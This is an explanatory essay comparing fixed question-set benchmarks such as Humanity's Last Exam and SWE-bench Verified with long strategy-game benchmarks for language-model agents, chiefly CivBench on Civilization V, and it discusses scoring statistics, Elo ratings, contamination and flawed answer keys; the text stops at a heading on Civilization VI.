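# Testing language-model agents in long strategic games, compared with fixed question sets

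## How a strategic game differs from a list of questions

Researchers compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using benchmarks, which are standard tests that every model takes under the same rules. Most benchmarks are lists of questions with known answers. Since about 2023, researchers have also built benchmarks from long games, in which a model runs an empire, a shop or a football club for hundreds of decisions, often against other models, and is scored on the result. The people who build these games argue that they test a kind of planning that no list of questions can test, and that they will stay difficult for strong models for longer. Both claims are open to dispute.

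### Questions with an answer key

A static question set is a benchmark of fixed questions written in advance. The model answers each question separately, a grader compares the answer with a key, and the score is the percentage correct. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, works this way.

The questions in a fixed set are independent, so a wrong answer to question 12 does not change question 13. Each question is a separate piece of evidence, and the uncertainty shrinks as the list grows. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). For 80% correct on 400 questions, that is two percentage points, so a one-point lead on such a test could easily be luck.

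### Acting in an environment

An LLM agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many turns, usually through tools, which are commands such as "order fifty cans" or "end turn". *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early suite of tests for such agents, describes the process formally. The environment starts each turn in a state s. The model receives an observation, often only part of that state, and picks an action a. A transition function T then produces the next state, s′ = T(s, a), and the loop repeats. One complete run, from starting state to final score, is called an episode.

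In a strategic game, as in other multi-step tasks, an agent is usually judged by the final outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked"; the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also warns that mistakes compound. A player who neglects to found a second city has fewer resources on every later turn, so early decisions change the later ones, whereas the questions in a fixed list stay the same whatever the earlier answers were.

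A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and carries out its actions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle on which models play each other, uses a fairly simple harness. On each turn, it gives the model a text description of the position and the history, requires one action in a fixed format, and allows a few retries after an invalid reply. Other harnesses summarize old turns, keep notes or delegate parts of the task to helper models.

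Researchers disagree about how much these choices matter. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable top models. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, in one harness and 55.4% in another, while six leading models in a single harness spanned only 4.9 points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on coding tasks, then reran many of the same combinations unchanged, a control that such comparisons usually lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same combination. No harness was consistently best, but harnesses did differ with particular models. One harness scored 8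 to 9 points below the other two with one model, and 14 points above one of those two with another model.

Liu and Han's experiment is the more careful evidence, but it covers office and programming tasks. Performance in a game of several hundred turns probably depends more on what the harness keeps in memory. In both cases, the score reflects the model and the harness together, so a ranking compares models fairly only if they all used the same harness.

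### Generative, competitive, longitudinal

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark *CivBench* uses the strategy game Civilization V, say that a test of strategic decision-making needs three properties. It must be generative, meaning that situations arise from play instead of being written beforehand. It must be competitive, with other players who pursue their own goals and respond to what the model does. It must also be longitudinal, so that early decisions change the situations the model faces much later in the same episode.

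These come apart. A chess puzzle has none of them, since somebody chose the position, the solution is fixed, and the next puzzle starts afresh. A simulated shop that a model runs alone is generative and longitudinal. What it stocks in the first week determines how much cash it has in the tenth, but no rival is trying to undercut it. A multiplayer game of Civilization has all three. (A single round of rock-paper-scissors is competitive and very little else.)

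Chen and colleagues give little argument for this requirement, and one could object that the lone shopkeeper plans too. Part of the disagreement is about what "strategic" means. In game theory, a choice is strategic when the best option depends on what other people will choose, so competition is present by definition. Someone who cares only about long-range planning doesn't need competition.

These properties also make results harder to compare and less precise. Two models that play a generative game never face exactly the same situations, so evaluators can't compare their answers item by item. In a competitive game, the result also depends on the other players. Length causes the most difficulty because hundreds of decisions produce one result. As Chen and colleagues point out, even a very long game yields a single win-or-loss signal. By the formula above, thirty games with a 50% win rate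 give a standard error of nine percentage points, compared with two for the 400-question exam.

A long strategic game tests whether a model can act on what it knows without being prompted. Civilization V, for example, has four main ways to win: domination, science, culture and diplomacy. Any model that has read about the game can list them, and a question set can check the list quickly. But suppose a rival is heading for a culture victory during a game. Each turn, the harness gives the model a report with dozens of figures. The rival's tourism figure rises slowly for a hundred turns, while a border war or an empty treasury looks more urgent. The model has to notice that figure without being asked about it. It has to compare it with values from fifty turns ago, which may no longer be in the text it can see, and work out where the trend leads. Then it has to give up part of its own plan to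 stop the rival in time.

A model can fail at any of those steps and still get full marks on the exam question. In one such failure, called the knowing–doing gap, the model states a correct plan but doesn't carry it out.

### How tests wear out

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways it happens: web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, blog posts and worked solutions repeat the questions, and some developers deliberately train on the test.

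Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured how much such exposure changes a score. Singh built 2,048 small database and programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and let an arbitrary private record determine which was right, so that reasoning alone couldn't find it. Singh then trained two versions of each of two models on the records for different halves of the tasks, so that for every task one version had seen the record and the other hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from the roughly 25% that guessing gives. I wouldn't carry those sizes over to real exams, where a model can reason its way to an answer and where nobody arranges for each leaked record to appear 32 times, as Singh did. The more useful finding is that exposure still helped after Singh reworded the tasks, so rewording a leaked question doesn't make it equivalent to a new one.

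A benchmark is saturated when top scores bunch so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require both that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to the ceiling, they call this stagnation. They rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

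The count of 29 depends heavily on how the saturation index is defined. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. Their index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. To keep huge test sets from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root when calculating the standard error. On a 400-question test where the leader scores 95% and the fifth model 93%, this gives an index of 0.93, or "very high". Using the full 400 questions gives 0.24, or "low". Across their 60 benchmarks, the two methods produce nearly the same order, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all scored 30% would count as saturated too.

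Games have no answer key to leak. Strategy guides are in the training data, but the player still has to work out what to do on turn 140 of a new map. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues claim that head-to-head play also prevents saturation, because the opponents improve along with the models. This holds only if the game is deep enough for better play to keep winning. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two competent players draw every time. The argument also doesn't cover a model that plays against a fixed script, because once the model wins every game, its score can't rise any further, as with a perfect score on an exam.

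### Ratings in place of percentages

When models play each other there is no percentage correct, and designers usually report Elo ratings, which come from chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the probability that A beats B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

For ratings of 1600 and 1400, the exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is about 0.316, and P is 1/1.316, or 76%. P is still 76% if both ratings rise by 1,000 points. Adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change P, so only the differences between ratings can be interpreted, in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) as in any other use of the scale.

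Benchmark designers usually fit all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ and sets the probability that A beats B at γa/(γa + γb). Setting R = 400 log₁₀ γ turns this into the Elo formula. The fitted strengths are those that best explain the recorded results, with a draw counted as half a win. Results from games with three or more players must first be split into pairs. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which covers ten strategy board games, counts the second-place player of three as having beaten the third and lost to the first. It sets the average rating in each comparison group to 1500.

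That 1500 is a convention. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put their weakest chess model at 0 instead, so ratings from the two tables can't be compared. A worse problem is that if every model improves by the same amount, the gaps between them don't change and the ratings show no progress. The remedy is an anchor, which is a fixed player, script or difficulty level that gives scores a meaning independent of which models take part. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes one version, which ties the scale to the average of unchanged baseline models so that adding new models doesn't shift it.

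The Bradley–Terry model also reduces each player to one number. If A is rated 200 points above B and B is rated 200 above C, the model implies that A beats C 91% of the time. If playing styles beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of ratings can fit the results.

### From AlphaGo to CivRealm

Researchers used games to measure AI long before language models. The famous systems of the 2010s each played one game or a small family of games. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go. The company's AlphaStar rivalled top professionals at StarCraft II, a real-time war game, after long training that relied heavily on human demonstrations. A language model, by contrast, is a general system that reads a description of the rules and starts playing.

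The first test suites for language-model agents appeared in 2023 and 2024. *AgentBench* (Liu and colleagues) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a card game and a web shop, with problems that took roughly 5 to 50 turns. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used ten small games, from tic-tac-toe to a simplified poker, and already used Elo ratings. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a full-sized game, Freeciv, which is an open-source relative of Civilization. Qi, Chen and colleagues estimate that the number of possible states in Freeciv grows from 10^15 to 10^650 during play. Together, the three suites showed that the models of 2023 and 2024 reasoned poorly over long stretches, almost always lost to a simple search program at games of pure calculation, and made little progress in Freeciv. These results don't show how far later models have overcome the same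 weaknesses.

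## Two question sets: Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam

In 2024, language-model agents were struggling with Freeciv, but the best-known exams for language models were becoming too easy. Models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, responded with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge.

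### Writing questions that models can't answer

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two organizations built the exam. Specialists in many fields submitted questions with short answers. The organizers tested every question on leading models and kept only those the models got wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which then went through two rounds of expert review. The organizers also kept a private set of questions so that they could check later whether a model had merely learned the public ones.

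Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks the replies. It picks out the final answer from each one and compares it with the answer key, which is much easier than solving the problem. When the exam launched, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%.

Low scores were partly a result of how the questions were selected, since the organizers had removed any that the models of the day could answer. The filter also favors faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question is kept. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 submission attempts had wrong keys. Nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass the filter, and they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The reviewers then had to find them in fields where few people can check an answer.

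### From 8% to 74%

Scores rose quickly. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) reported scores of 38.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 25.3% for GPT-5 in January 2026. Soon afterwards, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gave 48.4% for Gemini 3, probably in a different version or setting. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. Phan and colleagues had thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early, judging by the leaderboard that the Sydney article quotes.

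Scores "with tools" can't be compared directly with o1's, because they come from models that could run code and search the web. Tools helped from early on. Fortune (2025) reported a jump in score by OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches the web, within weeks of the launch. Web search can also inflate scores, because the questions and answers are online and a model can come across them unless the evaluator blocks those pages.

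The Sydney article argues that the exam has become a target, and that models have just improved at the kind of question it contains. That probably explains part of the improvement, but models have also improved on problems they can't have seen. The organizers of First Proof, a series of research-level math problems, release new batches of problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten in the second batch, which memorized answers can't explain.

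### Errors in the key

If some answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model can't reach 100%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one question about metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The key assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that picks it loses the mark.

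If 16% of the answer keys were wrong across the whole set, a flawless model would score about 84%, and 74.2% would be much closer to the maximum than it looks. The true share could well be different, because the reviewers looked only at multi-step physics questions, and Scale AI has removed some questions since the release and replaced some of those from a backup pool.

Outside researchers tried to repair the set too. Their version, HLE-Verified, includes a "Gold" subset of 668 questions whose wording and answers passed an audit (*ODSA*, 2026). For *The Missing Primitive* (2026), experts sampled 200 problems from the Gold questions and a second subset of revised ones. They dropped 18 as unsuitable and still found wrong official answers in 15 of the other 182. Correcting those answers changed 11 of the strongest model's replies from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, which raised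 its score by six percentage points.

Faults like these are the most likely reason the makers issued HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. All require an open answer, so a model can't gain marks by choosing among options. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test. It measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, so the new version doesn't leave much more room for improvement than the old one. Correcting an answer key tends to raise scores, if anything. The benefit of HLE-Diamond is that an answer marked wrong is more likely to actually be wrong.

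### SWE-bench Verified: when memory makes up for a bad test

Contamination is easier to see in SWE-bench Verified, a fixed list of tasks rather than questions. In each of its 500 tasks, a model gets the code of a real open-source Python project and a description of a problem to fix. The model works as an agent, reading and editing files over many turns. Small programs called unit tests then check the repaired code to determine whether it passes. But the tasks never change, so they can leak or contain errors, as exam questions can.

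OpenAI helped to create the list in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one task, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the problem with a differently named function fails.

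The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole list, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. That is well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*. If nobody could honestly pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible honest score would be about 84%, three points above the best score achieved.

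OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced parts of the original descriptions or repairs. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code.

The two problems make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. A better programmer without that memory would have failed. OpenAI didn't measure how much of the 80.9% score came from memory, so its evidence doesn't fully support its claim that recent gains increasingly reflect exposure. The evidence does show that a lead of two or three points on this list is meaningless.

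Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". In October 2026 it launched a series of benchmark reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Epoch had graded one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are across the field.

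### The case for fixed questions

People found many of these faults because the questions stay the same. Anyone with access to a fixed set can work through a question and dispute the answer key, which isn't possible with a turn in a strategy game.

Fixed questions also allow clean experiments. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on two versions of a graduate economics exam, one of which included irrelevant information as a red herring. When the models didn't have to explain their answers, the red herrings reduced accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. The questions were otherwise the same, so the added information must have caused the drop. In a long game, researchers would need many complete runs to separate the effect of such a change from luck.

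Repeating the test with the same settings gives nearly the same result. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice on 6,596 phrasings of grade-school math problems, with identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally in both directions, so overall accuracy barely changed. Different settings can change the result more. The Decoder reports that in a study by Epoch AI, one model's score on a set of graduate science questions ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. The harness had a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified scores.

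A fixed set is also cheap to run, since each question takes one prompt and one reply. *GardenBench* (2026) presents a set light enough to run every day. But in a discussion of whether benchmarks are doomed, one speaker at Epoch AI argued that new benchmarks cost more and more to create as AI becomes able to do more impressive tasks.

Unlike an Elo rating, Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% also doesn't depend on how other models perform. An evaluator can therefore compare a new model with one from last year without rerunning the old one, provided that the questions, answer key and settings haven't changed. Large question sets also give precise scores. If the questions are independent, a score of 74.2% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, and a score of 68% on HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

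### Right every time

A question set can also be made harder without making the individual questions harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, has 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

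Kelly and colleagues compare two ways of scoring repeated attempts. A model succeeds under pass@k if at least one of k attempts is right, while pass^k requires all k to be right. Their main measure, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed consistently across both repeated attempts and the variants in a family.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. By this usual measure, the test was nearly saturated when it was released. On family pass^4, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the best of them as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

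Requiring four correct answers in a row spreads high scores further apart. If a model answers correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right with probability p⁴. That is 88.5% for p = 0.97 and 96.1% for p = 0.99, so a gap of two percentage points becomes one of about seven and a half.

Scoring by family also increases the uncertainty. A score near 97% on 544 separate questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points, while a score near 86% on 136 families has one of about 3. The gap between two close models and the uncertainty both grow roughly fourfold, so the models are about as hard to tell apart as before.

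The stricter measure also shows how errors are spread. Two models could both get 97% on a single try. One might always fail the same 3% of families and answer the rest perfectly, so it would also score 97% on consistency. The other might make errors scattered across families and score about 88% on consistency. Someone who wants to automate a routine job would much prefer the first model, because its failures are predictable.

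On harder tasks, a model can succeed at least once much more often than it succeeds every time. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests models on 119 positions from Chinese chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at least once in three tries on 38.7% of them, and all three times on 5.9%.

Error rates on Humanity's First Exam don't measure how often models fail everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a less strict version of the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, but it matters little in a game that a model plays through text. The exam also leaves out multi-turn tasks, because Kelly and colleagues wanted the results to reflect the model and not its harness.

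### Hidden and renewed questions

Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions, so that models can't learn the rest from the web. This is now common practice, and five of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index are private. Secrecy guards against leaks, but scores still approach the maximum as models improve, which may be why Akhtar and colleagues saw no visible difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, is private, and Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI corrected or removed about 42% of the original problems for the second version.

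Another remedy is to keep writing new questions. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from online contests as they appear, so an evaluator can test a model on problems published after its training. This works only while somebody keeps the collection up to date. *ODSA*, from November 2026, reports that the latest release stops at April 2025. Current models have probably trained on material from after that date. First Proof's problems are newer, but each batch has only ten, so a score of six or seven has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

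Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google also opened a three-week contest, with $50,000 in prizes, to find tasks that leading models still fail. If those tasks become a new exam, the first scores will be low for the same reason that o1's was, because people will have chosen the questions that current models get wrong.

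## Civilization V and VI: running an empire for hundreds of turns

With Civilization, evaluators don't have to search for hard tasks, because the players create problems for each other. Each player starts in the ancient world with little more than a settler and a few warriors. They then found cities, research technologies and deal with their neighbors until somebody wins.

Two unrelated groups have built benchmarks on Civilization games, and both named theirs CivBench. In the Civilization V benchmark, the model sets policy and the game's own AI carries it out, while in the Civilization VI benchmark the model gives the orders itself.

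### Policy from the model, orders from the game

*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Civilization V CivBench runs on. The system uses Vox Populi, a modified version of the game in which volunteers have spent more than a decade improving the computer-controlled players. Each player has a strategic module, which sets the civilization's goals, and a tactical module, which moves the units and runs the cities. For some players, Vox Deorum replaces the strategic module with a language model.

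Every turn, the model reads a report on its own civilization, its rivals, the military situation and recent events. It picks which of the four types of victory to pursue, which technology to research next and which social policy to adopt. It also sets 34 numerical priorities, which the game calls flavors. For example, raising "expansion" makes the tactical module more likely to found new cities, but the model doesn't choose where. The model can also make its civilization friendlier or more hostile toward a particular rival, but the built-in AI decides whether to declare war.

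A civilization can have about ten cities and fifty units by the middle of the game, and asking a language model about each of them would be slow and expensive. Leaving these details to a tactical module also helps the model survive a full game. In CivRealm, models that handled the details themselves struggled to do so, while civilizations run through Vox Deorum had survival rates above 97%. The unmodified AI survived about as often, so the tactical module is probably the main reason for the high survival rates.

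For the benchmark, Chen and colleagues ran 307 eight-player games. They tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen-3.5. Each model played in two setups. In the "Simple" setup, the model reads the full report. In the "Briefed" setup, helper agents running on GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker models, summarize details about cities, armies and events. The main model can set what the helpers focus on.

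In a typical game, three models each took one seat per setup, and the unmodified AI took two seats. That AI anchors the benchmark's ratings at 1500. In 50 further games, Chen and colleagues had it play against a deliberately poor strategist called Null. Each turn, Null resets the numerical priorities to their default values and picks technologies and policies at random. The tactical module still moves Null's units and runs its cities competently, so Null does much better than a player making truly random moves would. Its results indicate how well a civilization does with almost no strategy.

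### From a game to a rating

Win counts would have been too imprecise to tell the models apart. In eight-player games, an average player wins one in eight, but over 60 games its win rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

Chen and colleagues therefore estimated how well each player was doing throughout the game. The calculation has five steps:

1. A small neural network, the estimator, takes the state of the game on one turn and gives each player a chance of winning. The eight chances add up to 100%. Its inputs are 23 measures, such as population, technology and votes in the World Congress, plus how far the game has progressed.
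2. Chen and colleagues average each player's estimates over the whole game and give later turns more weight. If the weight rises in proportion to progress, the second half of the game counts for three quarters of the average.
3. They divide each average by that of the strongest player in the same game. If somebody else won, they correct the standings to put the winner first.
4. They use a regression to remove the advantage or disadvantage of the civilization each player happened to get.
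5. They fit a Bradley–Terry model to the adjusted standings, which gives the Elo ratings.

Suppose the estimator gives player A chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% at four evenly spaced points in a game, the last of them at the end. Player B gets 40%, 40%, 35% and 20%. With weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, A averages 30% and B averages 30.5%. B therefore counts as slightly stronger over the whole game, even though A was well ahead at the end. If A then wins by completing a spaceship, the correction in step 3 moves A to the top. Chen and colleagues had to make this correction in 146 of 551 games, or 26.5%. (The 551 include the 50 Null games and 194 games in which the unmodified AI played only against itself, which they added as training data for the estimator.)

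The adjustment in step 4 matters because some civilizations are much stronger than others. In the Vox Deorum study, Chen and colleagues found that playing as Songhai raised the chance of winning by 31.7 percentage points, while playing as Babylon lowered it by 19. No language model had nearly as large an effect. Without the adjustment, some players in the benchmark would move up or down two or three places.

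Ranking all eight players gives 28 pairwise comparisons, while recording only the winner gives seven. The 28 aren't independent, since a lucky start can lift a player above all seven rivals at once, but they still provide more evidence than the winner alone.

### Checking the estimator

These ratings depend on the estimator's accuracy, which Chen and colleagues checked in three ways, always using games left out of its training data. They first measured how well it predicts the winner, using AUC, the probability that the estimator gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen winning position than to a randomly chosen losing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The score that Civilization displays reaches 0.825, and the best estimator reaches 0.865. That average includes the early turns, when nobody could know who will win.

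The added complexity seems worthwhile even though it improves the result only from 0.825 to 0.865, because the game's score predicts the winner well only when somebody wins by conquest. Players who win through science, culture or diplomacy often don't have the highest score, so a benchmark based on it would favor models that pursue conquest.

A further check found that the estimators mostly rely on sensible signals. In the simplest one, a regression, the strongest predictors of defeat are falling behind in technology and in social policies, while a high game score predicts victory. In the neural network, measures of military strength and war contribute surprisingly little, even for conquest victories. Chen and colleagues suggest that the score already reflects military power, and that a snapshot of one turn can't show whether a campaign is gaining ground. A model may therefore get no credit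 for a successful invasion until the captured cities start to count.

Finally, they calculated the ratings with each of seven estimators. The rankings were very similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. I find this the least convincing of the checks because six of the seven estimators learn from largely the same measures in the same games, so they could easily have the same error.

A harder test separates games with language models from games without them, so the estimator has to predict results for an unfamiliar kind of player. Its AUC falls from 0.865 to 0.844, which is still higher than the AUC of the game's score under either condition. The estimator has therefore learned more than how the built-in AI wins.

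### No model beat the built-in strategist

None of the 14 combinations of model and setup consistently beat the unmodified AI. Four were statistically level with it: Kimi-K2.5 (1503), Qwen-3.5 (1496) and MiniMax-M2.5 (1491) with briefings, and Sonnet 4.5 (1497) without briefings. All 14 scored higher than Null (1339).

Null is rated 161 points below the unmodified AI, so by the Elo formula it would rank higher about 28% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(161/400)) = 0.28). That is a lot for a player with almost no strategy, and it shows how much of the game the tactical module handles for every player. An expert-written strategy adds 161 points, and differences between the models have to show up mostly within that range. Nobody knows how far above 1500 a perfect strategist could get with the same tactical module.

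Briefings helped some models and hurt another:

| Model | Full report | With briefings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

Sonnet 4.5 leads Kimi-K2.5 by 61 points when both read the full report but trails it by 105 when both read summaries, so testing only one setup would have missed the reversal. Perhaps Sonnet could use the details that a weaker model left out of the summaries, while Kimi and Qwen benefited from a shorter text. Chen and colleagues found that models that instructed their helpers more often tended to gain more, but Sonnet gave frequent instructions and still got worse. Sonnet played only 28 games in each setup, so the size of its decline is uncertain.

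Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark as unsaturated. That was true in April 2026 for these seven models, most of which were open-weight and cheap to run. No ratings for newer models appear to have been published, and another 2026 model might well beat a set of handwritten rules. It is therefore unclear whether the benchmark is hard to saturate or whether nobody has yet entered a strong enough player.

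### Looking strong and winning

Chen and colleagues define strategic capability as the ability to turn decisions into winning potential, which a player may never use. The estimator gives two players the same chance of winning if their positions look alike, even if one is much better at finishing a game. The rating therefore mostly leaves out the extra wins that come from finishing well.

The correction for winners does little to change this. Moving a winner to the top of a ranking changes at most seven of its 28 pairwise comparisons, so correcting 146 games changes at most 1,022 of the 15,428 comparisons, or 7%. Chen and colleagues found that leaving out the correction doesn't change the top ten places. They take this as a sign that the ratings are robust, but it also means that the ratings barely depend on who won those games.

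This matters only if language models are bad at winning from favorable positions, and there is a hint in the Vox Deorum study that they are. Chen and colleagues compared two models with the built-in AI over 2,327 four-player games. Civilizations led by GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher relative to the leading player than those led by the built-in AI (+1.3%), but won slightly less often (−2.65 percentage points). GLM-4.6 showed the same pattern (+1.8% and −1.61 points). None of these differences is statistically significant, and the scores come from the game, not from the later estimator. Still, Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble turning favorable positions into victories.

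A problem of that size would be small but not negligible. In a game between four otherwise equal players, a shortfall of 2.65 percentage points means winning about 22% of the time instead of 25%, which corresponds to roughly 25 Elo points. All four combinations that matched the built-in AI rated between 1491 and 1503. If their true ratings are 25 points lower, they are slightly weaker than the built-in AI.

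The ratings are a reasonable guide to which models build stronger empires, but they are less reliable for predicting which models win, especially when the ratings are close. Researchers could test this directly by adding up the estimator's predictions for each model and comparing the total with the number of games the model won. Chen and colleagues plan to release the turn-by-turn statistics, which would let others run this test.

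### Changing plans too late

Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% of its time pursuing a science victory with the full report and 78% with briefings. The two versions usually played in the same game, so they were often competing for the same victory. MiniMax-M2.5, with the full report, usually pursued a culture victory but got its best rating when it mainly pursued diplomacy. Chen and colleagues give that rating, which is based on 15 games, as 1713 in one passage and about 1660 in another. MiniMax may also have turned to diplomacy mostly in games that already favored it.

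Most models changed the type of victory they were pursuing two to six times per game, while the built-in AI did so almost 20 times. In a pattern Chen and colleagues call reactive, the models usually switched when their chance of winning was already well below 12.5%, the average in an eight-player game.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. In an eight-player game, when one player has a 50% chance of winning, the other seven average about 7%. Most players are therefore below 12.5%, an equal share, for much of the game, and would be below it at most points when they could change course. The comparison with the built-in AI is more informative, because the same arithmetic applies to it and it changes course sooner. But frequent switching isn't necessarily good play, and a model that keeps to its plan may simply be persistent.

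Some examples look like plain misjudgment. In the Vox Deorum games, Chen and colleagues saw models that were losing a war switch to "WinningWars", a setting that makes the tactical module more aggressive, and this hastened their defeat.

The harness may also be partly responsible for late reactions. In the benchmark's Simple setup, the model receives the current state, the latest events, and its own settings and reasons from the previous turn. It has no older figures for comparison, so a late reaction could reflect missing memory as much as poor judgment. The helpers in the Briefed setup get a summary from about five turns earlier, which is still very little history for a game of several hundred turns.

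### The price of a stable rating

To find out how many games a rating takes to settle, Chen and colleagues added one player's games to the data one at a time and recalculated its rating after each. The rating for Sonnet 4.5 with the full report settled within 20 games, while those for Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 took 50 to 60. Qwen-3.5 started at about 1550 after a few good results, then fell to around 1450 after 20 games and 1425 after 50 or 60. A test of only ten games could have led to the conclusion that Qwen-3.5 was better than the built-in AI.

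The language models cost an estimated $10,497 to run, before any discounts. With the full report, one game cost about 65 cents for GPT-OSS-120B and about $52 for Sonnet 4.5. At those rates, sixty games would cost about $39 with GPT-OSS-120B and $3,100 with Sonnet, not counting the opponents. Sonnet filled 3% of the language models' places but accounted for 23% of the bill, which explains why it played so few games. Each game took about a day to run on an ordinary four-core machine.

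### Giving the orders in Civilization VI

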